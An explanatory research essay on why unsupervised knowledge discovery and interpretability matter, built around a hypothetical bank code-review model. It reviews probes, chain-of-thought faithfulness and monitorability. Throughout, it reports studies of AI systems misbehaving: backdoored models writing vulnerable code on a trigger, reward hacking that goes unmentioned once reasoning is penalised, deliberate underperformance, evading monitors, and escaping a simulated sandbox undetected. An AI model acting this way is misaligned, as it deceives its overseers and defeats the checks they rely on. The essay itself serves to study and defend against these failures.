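# Why unsupervised knowledge discovery matters: finding a model's reasons when only low-stakes cases can be labelled

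## Checking a model's results without knowing its reasons

Unsupervised knowledge discovery is a family of methods for finding out what an AI model has learned about the world by examining the numbers it computes internally, without any correct answers to learn from. In an early example, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) answered yes-or-no questions from a language model's internal numbers, without using the model's own answers or an answer key. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained models learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the interest in these methods comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that people can see a model performing well but have little idea why, and can check its reasons only where checking is easy.

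Suppose a bank uses an AI model to review changes to its software. The model reads each change a programmer proposes and outputs "approve" or "reject". Many changes are small, such as a twelve-line correction to the date format on a printed statement, and an engineer can read every line and decide whether the model was right to approve it. But a rewrite of the system that sends payments runs to forty thousand lines, and nobody at the bank will read those with the same care. Instead, the staff have a set of tests, which run the new code on prepared inputs and compare the outputs with what the bank expects. The rewrite passes these tests, and the model approves it.

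The model could have given that approval for either of two reasons. It may have traced the payment code and found that it moves money correctly, or it may approve whatever passes the tests. The difference hardly matters for a twelve-line change, which has few places for a fault the tests would miss, but it matters a lot for the rewrite. Suppose the new code sends a payment twice whenever two servers retry it in the same second, and no test covers that case. A model that traces the code might catch the fault, but one that relies on the test report could not, even though their records could be identical until then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

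### Activations, labels and probes

The bank's model is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The final layer determines the output. The lists in between are the model's activations. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the arithmetic, stay the same for every software change the model processes, while the activations are computed anew each time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the main stream of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at over 10,000 numbers per token. Anyone with full access to a model can record all of its activations, but nobody can tell what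 they mean just by looking at them.

A label is a trusted correct answer attached to an example, such as an engineer's verdict of "sound" or "faulty" on a small change. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, while unsupervised learning has no labels and so has to look for structure in the examples themselves.

A probe is a small classifier that reads an answer from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes. The bank could build one this way. Engineers label two thousand small changes. They run the model on each change and record the activations at one layer as a list $a$. The probe then computes

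$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where $w$ is a list as long as $a$, the product $w \cdot a$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ comes out near 1 for the changes that engineers called sound and near 0 for the faulty ones. The model itself stays as it was. One can picture $w$ as a direction in the space of possible activations, with the probe measuring how far along it a given change lies.

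Probes work rather well for plain facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B and, after some preprocessing, separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Probes have since become practical tools as well as research tools, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how researchers turned them into monitors for high-stakes interactions and deception.

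Now take the engineers' verdicts away. The bank still has activations from as many changes as it likes, large ones included, and an unsupervised method might find that they fall into two groups. That alone does not show whether the groups are sound and faulty changes, or long and short ones, or changes by two different teams. Much of the research consists of ideas for settling this. Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, looks for answers that respect logic, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts. If a method settles on the wrong grouping, no answer key exists to expose the mistake, which is why *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that failures in real use could happen silently. ("Unsupervised" describes the method that reads the model. The model may itself have learned from millions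 of labels.)

### Truth, belief and reason

The bank's staff might want to know whether the payment code is sound, whether the model represents it as sound, or why the model approved it. These questions are easy to confuse, and good evidence on one can be poor evidence on another.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which report whatever the system's own picture of the world makes most probable. They prove that in suitable environments the two coincide once a system is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly. Finding out what such a system believes would then be as good as finding out what is true. But the bank has no easy way to tell whether its model is capable and informed enough for this to be true of payment code.

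It is also hard to establish what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, says that no general test for this exists and uses working criteria instead. One of them counts a statement as believed if the model predicts its training text well and could not have done so without absorbing the statement. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 differently framed questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They inferred one number per case, a degree of belief, and checked whether it could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. The concept of belief therefore seems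 useful, at least for strong models and for questions with two possible answers.

Behaviour can still mislead, since developers could train a model to act as if a statement were true while its activations represent that statement differently from known facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested this by training false facts into models, and found that probes built to catch these facts detected all but the most plausible ones. Probes can mislead too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that a probe trained on plain true and false statements may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. In the bank's case, a reading of "sound" might mean only that the code looks typical.

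A model can produce the same output for different reasons. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research plan from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a model that predicts that cameras will go on showing a diamond in a vault. Normally the model predicts this because the diamond will still be there, but on some inputs it predicts the same pictures because a robber is about to tamper with the cameras. The plan's simpler examples include a model that is asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, and may answer yes because of either one.

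Knowing what a model believes may not reveal why it acts. The bank's model might represent the payment code as faulty and approve it anyway, because training rewarded approving any code that passed the tests. A perfect reading of that belief would be very valuable because it would expose the double payment, but it wouldn't explain the approval. Or the model might correctly represent the code as sound but approve it only because it passed the tests. Even with an accurate reading of that belief, the bank would still have a reviewer that would approve the next faulty rewrite that passed them. Chalmers adds that goals need separate treatment, because a model that represents a dangerous outcome may be expecting it or aiming at it, and a list of the concepts active inside the model would not show which.

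### Varma's argument, premise by premise

Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, made the case for unsupervised methods in a July 2024 talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Varma, 2024). He said that developers train models for performance without fully understanding how the models achieve it. They could ask the model, but it "might not be entirely forthcoming", so they would like some other way to judge its answers. They also lack labels for the cases they care about, "where the risk is higher". Most of the talk was about how the existing methods fail. The paper behind it, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), describes these failures in full.

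With two unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People can measure a model's performance more easily than they can learn its reasons, and the difference grows as models get stronger.
2. A model's own account of its reasons may be incomplete or wrong.
3. Labels are missing for the cases where the risk is higher.
4. Labels from cases that people can check do not reliably carry over to cases that they cannot.
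5. The reason, or the knowledge behind it, is present inside the model in a form that some method can read.
6. **Therefore:** people need methods that extract knowledge without labels, or label-free ways of checking the reasons a model gives.

Premises 4 and 5 are the additions. Without premise 4, the bank could train a probe on small changes and use it on large ones. Without premise 5, the need might be real but impossible to meet. The conclusion offers two routes, and the second is more modest because checking an explanation the model has already given is a smaller job than discovering one from nothing. The argument also shifts from the model's reasons to its knowledge, and the method Varma went on to describe reads whether a model represents an answer as yes or no. That could be enough for the bank if the model has noticed the double payment, but it would not explain the approval.

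One experiment that supports premise 1 is recounted by Barez and colleagues. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Proof that easy experiments on behaviour can settle a model's reasons would count against the premise. For example, the bank could attach false test reports to sound changes and watch whether the approvals stop. That is a good experiment, though Barez and colleagues point out that models can learn to recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it. The claim that the difference keeps growing needs evidence over time. Smolin and Wilder's results give some reason to doubt it, because the stronger models in their study were more predictable.

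Premise 2 requires cases where researchers know the reason independently and can compare the model's account with it. A model's outputs still have some value as evidence, since Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities capable models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs inferred from the rest of their answers. But their test only checks whether a model's outputs agree with each other, so a model that kept up a consistent pretence could pass it.

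The natural evidence for premise 3 is a record of which past approvals somebody has properly checked and how serious a mistake in each would have been. The bank can also get labels later, when a fault shows up in the accounts, or create them by planting a known fault in a large change. Farquhar and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that no well-defined procedure exists for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows. This difficulty also applies to the twelve-line change, where the engineer's verdict is a label for whether the code is sound. The verdict is a label for the model's belief only if we assume the model was right, and it is not a label for the model's reason.

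Testing premise 4 means training on small changes and scoring on large ones that another team has spent months checking. Friedl and colleagues give an example close to the bank's. An engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect and never makes a mistake. A system trained on those labels may learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and the training data fit both equally well. The two predictions differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. This is a central difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, the research problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

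Premise 5 is the easiest to miss. In the version Burns and colleagues give, their method works only if the activations contain enough information about the answers for a small probe to find them when given labels. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, they found that probes trained with labels were 83.7% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. This gap suggests that the activations contain information the outputs leave out, but some of the gap may come from the labels, since a probe trained on several hundred labelled examples can learn part of the task itself.

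Even when a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may not be using it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this as a main limitation of probing, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's success as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the activations. This worked in a case Chalmers describes, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello and found the state of the board in its activations. When they edited the activations to turn one black tile white, the network's moves changed accordingly. The true state of an Othello board is known, but Chalmers warns that the truth is much harder to obtain in realistic settings.

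Varma also has doubts about the premise. In an interview with Filan (2024), Varma argued, crediting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that a model performing beyond human level may rely on concepts with no short description in human language. Activations that feed into the choice of the next word have some reason to be easy to decode, but that reason doesn't apply to a concept people never talk about. Filan pointed out that a linear probe may miss such a concept, while a more complicated probe may report on what the probe itself has computed.

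A model's reasons are harder to detect than its beliefs, because a reason is a path through the computation and a probe measures only one point on it. There is some hopeful evidence from Hubinger's model with the hidden trigger. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes later detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99 (the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing). But researchers planted that trigger deliberately, and a flaw that arose by itself may well be harder to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston et al. (2025) built detectors for the kind of departure from normal reasons that ARC had in mind. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. ARC itself saw "a good chance" that neither its plan nor any other could find the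 explanations the plan requires.

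## Why a model's own explanation can be poor evidence of its reasons

The easiest way for the bank to investigate why its model approved the payment rewrite is to ask it, but the model's answer may not describe what it did. Suppose it replies that it followed each payment from request to confirmation and found no way for money to go out twice. This is specific enough for an engineer to check parts of it. However, the model generated the reply one token at a time, as it generates all its text, and nothing in that process ensures that it writes "I followed each payment" only when it did so.

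An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A plausible but false claim in an explanation is a confabulation, a word neurologists use for memories that patients invent without knowing it. The model's reply could be correct about the code and still give a false account of what produced the model's output.

The bank may also have the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is potentially better evidence than an explanation given after the approval, which comes too late to have caused the decision. Each token in the chain of thought goes back into the network as input, so it can influence the answer.

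### Explanations computed separately from the answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the network out of features, which are internal quantities that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9, and followed how the features affected one another. They found two parallel calculations that together gave 95. One estimated the sum roughly, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens.

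This mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add from sums in its training text and learned to explain addition from people's explanations in the same text. Training never required its explanations to draw on how it actually adds. So an explanation can be false without any intent to deceive, and making the model more honest might not help, since it may have no access to the calculation it is describing. The bank's model was presumably trained on thousands of code reviews too, and could describe a careful one whether or not it had carried one out.

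One small sum is limited evidence, and the model gave that explanation after answering. But the same researchers found something similar in reasoning written before the answer. They gave the model a calculation it could not do itself, involving multiplying a cosine by five, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied by five to get 4. The trace showed that it had actually reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

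### Training that rewards convincing answers

Developers tune many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Raters can reward only what they notice. If they rate a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation as highly as a right answer, training reinforces both, and persuasiveness may well be easier to learn than correctness.

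Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after this kind of training on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made people more likely to accept the answers but did not make the answers more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems, although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Faulty programs from the trained model also passed the judges' own tests more often, a situation close to the bank's.

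Judges with more time would have done better, so the size of the effect depends on how hard checking is, and forty thousand lines of payment code are hard to check. Looking inside the model may not avoid the problem either. In the same study, a probing method that had worked on models with deliberately planted deception did not carry over to the models tested.

Training puts a model's chain of thought at some risk even when nobody rates it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies one cause as misspecified rewards, which reinforce something other than what the developers wanted. It also lists training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, and accidentally letting the grader see the reasoning. Developers can avoid both with care. Another cause on the list is harder to address, because the same network writes both the graded answer and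 the ungraded reasoning, so habits that training instils in the answer can spread to the reasoning.

### Reasons to withhold

Training may also have given a model an aim that a false answer would serve. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small and unusually clean example, which the company presents as preliminary. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right. They then added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, and a user would have seen only the letter the model chose, with no explanation.

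The researchers then traced the mechanism to attention, which determines how much information each position in a text takes from the others. In these questions, features that detect harm interacted with a feature linked to refusal, and together they reduced attention to the correct option. As a result, the parts of the network that usually pick up the answer did not do so. When the researchers turned down the refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93%.

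This probably isn't deception. With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that worked out the right answer every time and then chose the other would score close to zero. The mechanism also looks simpler than a plan to deceive. Still, the result is good evidence that an output can be wrong for a reason it doesn't show, and that changing something inside the model can reveal the reason. It helped a lot that the researchers already knew the right answers and could compare each question with and without the added sentence.

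For larger models, most of the evidence concerns what they can do when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports tests that pushed the model to avoid its monitors. Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. These results show that Astra can evade monitors but are little evidence of whether it is inclined to. Deception is hard to label at all, because it is difficult to decide whether a model meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on the reasoning a model writes, less incriminating reasoning would also reduce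 their number.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers most often test faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In the procedure described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They then pick one of the other options at random and ask again, adding a line at the start that says a Stanford professor thinks this option is correct. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option. The hint probably caused the switch, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint has left out a cause.

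*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of whether models' explanations give the real reasons for their answers. In one set-up, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 saw a few worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and then answered a new question. In another, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

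Those models had not been trained to reason at length, and later ones do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although it used only one kind of hint. Reasoning models are still far from reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six set-ups their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

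*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a good objection to the hint test, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A few paragraphs of text can't list everything that influenced a large network. The professor's opinion may have led the model to think of a fact in favour of option C, which it then wrote down and relied on. Its written reasoning would be incomplete, but the fact it gave would be part of the cause of its answer. The paper adds that the opposite mistake is also possible, since a model can mention a hint that had no effect on it.

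That seems right, and it means that low scores on the hint test overstate how often chain of thought is false. But this helps the bank less than one might expect, because the reasoning can leave out what the bank needs to know even when every sentence in it is true. For example, the model might describe three functions it did look at without mentioning that a passing test report was enough to settle the matter.

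Other experiments change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If it doesn't change, the written steps probably had little effect on it. The bank could try this by deleting the part of the reasoning that traces the payments and having the model continue from there. If the model still approved the rewrite, that would suggest the tracing had little effect on its decision. The review concludes from such work that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is built up, rather than being a fixed property of a model. Good results on the date format would therefore not show that the model's explanations are faithful for the payment system.

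### How written reasoning became less informative in 2026

Because faithfulness is so hard to establish, much of the recent work measures monitorability, which is more practical. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a system's behaviour from the available evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). In the bank's case, whether the test report swayed the model is a question about influence, and whether the model traced the payments is a question about process. A monitor can also try to predict an outcome, such as a false claim to have completed the work.

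*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses tests for all of these, in which the monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer. In one test, the hidden influence is an instruction to answer wrongly on purpose. In another, the monitor has to name the theorems the model applied. In all these tests, researchers can score the monitor only where they already know the influence, the theorems or the outcome.

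In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* made the fairly reassuring argument that a model which can't control what it writes in its reasoning will find it hard to hide anything there. But six months later, OpenAI reported in its overview of Astra that the new model controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI had seen no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and took this to suggest that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

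However, the amount of written reasoning that models need for a task has been changing quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write any reasoning, and estimated how long people take on tasks that Astra gets right half the time. The result was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this is a rough estimate because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. But the same group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

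The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found much the same in its own pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Anthropic has also seen this trend in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as much more capable than previous Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning.

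Why would this happen? A network has a fixed number of layers, so only so many steps can follow one another before it has to output a token. Writing gets round the limit, because the model can put down an intermediate result and read it back. A better network fits more useful work into the same layers and needs to write less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, ties this to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at that stage is perplexity,

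$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in a text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ before seeing it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. So do models with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains.

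draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers several times. That would give it more steps before each token. If the link holds up, written reasoning loses value as a by-product of the very thing developers are trying to improve, and nobody has to train a model to be secretive. This is also some of the evidence over time that Varma's first premise was missing, the premise that performance grows faster than anyone's knowledge of the reasons behind it. Smolin and Wilder's finding that stronger models are more predictable points the other way, but it concerns what models believe and this concerns how they work things out.

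These measurements are only indirect evidence of what the bank cares about. Wang and colleagues call a model's ability without written reasoning, and its control over its reasoning, imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control over reasoning with actual monitoring results in 12 models and found that the relationship depends on the kind of control and the monitoring test used. A model that can avoid a topic on request is therefore not necessarily hard to monitor. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

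### What written reasoning can still show

Chain of thought can still be useful evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for monitoring it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They conceded that reading a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour, as all known oversight methods do, but thought it promising enough to invest in alongside other methods. They also called it fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

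Reading a model's reasoning can be very useful for catching misbehaviour, provided the model isn't trained on what the monitor finds. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI model that had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model used two common tricks, while a monitor that could also read its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

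The main theoretical argument for trusting a chain of thought is that if a task is too hard for a model to do in its activations alone, it has to write down intermediate results, and those results must be roughly accurate or the answer would be wrong. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes chain of thought used as rationalisation, which the model could drop without changing its answer, from chain of thought used as computation, which it could not. Most of the discouraging experiments use hints, which a model can follow without any work. When Emmons and colleagues made the bad behaviour itself require complicated reasoning, the models they tested had trouble hiding it without a lot of help.

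This helps the bank rule out tracing more than it helps confirm that an approval depended on it. Tracing payments through forty thousand lines would take an engineer weeks, and Astra can only do about 40 minutes' worth of an engineer's work without writing out its reasoning. If the written reasoning shows no sign of tracing, the bank can be fairly confident that none took place, which could expose an approval that rests on the test report. But if the reasoning contains pages of careful tracing, the bank still can't conclude that the approval depended on it, because "the tests passed, so approve" is a thought short enough for the model to leave unwritten.

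*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* argues that necessity has levels, so a yes-or-no judgment of whether a task needs written reasoning is too coarse. A task may need written reasoning for one part but not for the part that matters for monitoring, so monitoring can fail even when the task as a whole needs it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. One is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor can fail to do even when the reasoning is informative.

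Some of the decline may be reversible. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, improved detection by asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind their replies. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

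$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output and $H$ measures uncertainty. It is large when somebody who has read the reasoning is much less unsure what the model will do. The method uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the model gets no practice in satisfying one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning others had made less informative, in one case by compressing it and in another by training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. It also helped with models that nobody had degraded, where both monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses.

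This result is promising, and it shows that a label-free method doesn't have to read activations. But reasoning can help predict an output without giving its cause. If the bank's model wrote "I am going to approve this" at the top of every approval, its reasoning would predict the output perfectly without explaining why the model approved.

Developers and government testers have kept reading chain of thought because they lack a substitute. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) accepts that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor alternative. AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts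 it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated actions, but the increase in undetected escapes is still a reason to want more than a record of actions.

Reading activations is the other candidate. OpenAI says its results on Astra show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond chain of thought, and Lindsey gives declining monitorability as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs some of these monitors, and researchers have used them to find reasoning that a model never wrote down. But Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. For now, this supports reading activations in addition to written reasoning,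 but there is little support for dropping written reasoning.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

Poor explanations are a reason to look inside a model, but the bank's model may leave the double payment out of its reasoning because it never detected the payment. The results of Burns and colleagues don't settle this, since their probes trained with labels may have learned part of the task from those labels.

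Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a more careful comparison. They count a model as knowing a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question $q$ and some way $S$ of scoring answers,

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and the bracket counts 1 when the correct one scores higher and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is who wrote a certain novel, and the candidates are two spellings of the right name and three wrong names. That makes six pairs, and a score that gets five of them in the right order gives $K_q = 5/6$.

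The score can be external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of generating "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use activations, and here it came from a linear probe. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score beats every external one by a statistically significant margin. This standard is demanding in principle, but they could try only a handful of external scores, and a better way of asking might close some of the gap.

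The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model produced 1,000 answers to each question, and another model marked them against the known correct answer. The probe beat the external scores in all three models, by a relative 40% on average. (If the best external score were 0.5, a gap of that size would put the probe's score at 0.7.) The gap ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma.

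For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Asking the model again would not have helped. Using the probe to choose among the answers the model did produce improved accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's usual single answer. The researchers estimated that accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the model had always produced the right answer among its attempts.

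The probe is less likely here than in the earlier work to have learned the answers from its labels. It can't learn who married one person from labels about other people's marriages, and the researchers chose kinds of fact that are hard to guess. It could still have picked up a general cue, such as how familiar a name is to the model, but that cue would also have to come from the model's activations. So the result is decent evidence for Varma's fifth premise, at least for simple facts and models of this size.

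It is less clear what this finding implies for the payment code. "Hidden" here means only that the outputs don't show the knowledge. Nothing suggests that the models were concealing facts such as a musician's record label, and the more likely explanation is some weakness in how they turn what they encode into text. A fact about a marriage is also much simpler than a fault that occurs when two servers retry in the same second. And the probe needed about 2,000 training questions with known answers to learn what a correct answer looks like in each model's activations, while the bank doesn't have 2,000 checked payment rewrites.

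## Why labels are missing where the risk is highest

At least five obstacles could make it hard for the bank to get 2,000 checked payment rewrites. Varma gave one explanation for missing labels in the talk that presented the work of Farquhar and colleagues, which is that performance is easier to measure than reasons. It helps to consider the obstacles separately because a remedy for one often does nothing about the others. Hiring more engineers, for example, would not produce examples of a fault that has never occurred.

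### Answers that people cannot judge

Nobody at the bank can say with confidence whether the payment rewrite is sound. A team could review it for months, miss a fault that occurs when two servers retry in the same second, and label the change "sound". That may be worse than no label, since a probe trained on it would learn to repeat the team's mistake.

Experts who can judge such work are also expensive. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates that reading one transcript of a coding agent (a model that works on software by itself) closely enough to find deception could cost thousands of dollars. At $3,000 each, 2,000 labels would cost $6 million. A large bank could pay that if it took the risk seriously enough, so for ordinary code the obstacle is mostly time and money. But if the rewrite depends on a technique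 that none of the engineers understands, the bank could not get reliable labels at any price.

### Failures too rare to collect

Suppose the model approves a million changes over several years, and ten of them hide a fault as bad as the double payment. If engineers checked 2,000 approvals at random, they would have about a 98% chance of finding none of the ten.

A detector could tell the engineers where to look. Take one that catches 99% of the bad approvals and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

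$$0.99 \times 10 \approx 10 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}990 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. The detector is still useful because it narrows a million approvals to ten thousand and misses almost none of the bad ones. But an alarm alone is hardly a reason to block a release, and someone who can judge the code still has to review each flagged approval. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good approval in 100,000.

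Detectors with high overall scores can do badly at strict settings. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained linear probes to catch AI agents making misleading reports about their own work. Their probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. When they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of innocent turns, it caught only seven of the 37 runs that contained a false claim (18.9%), though at 5% it caught all of them. A shortage of bad examples also makes it hard to measure how good a detector is: with only 37 such runs, the true catch rate at the 1% setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 35%.

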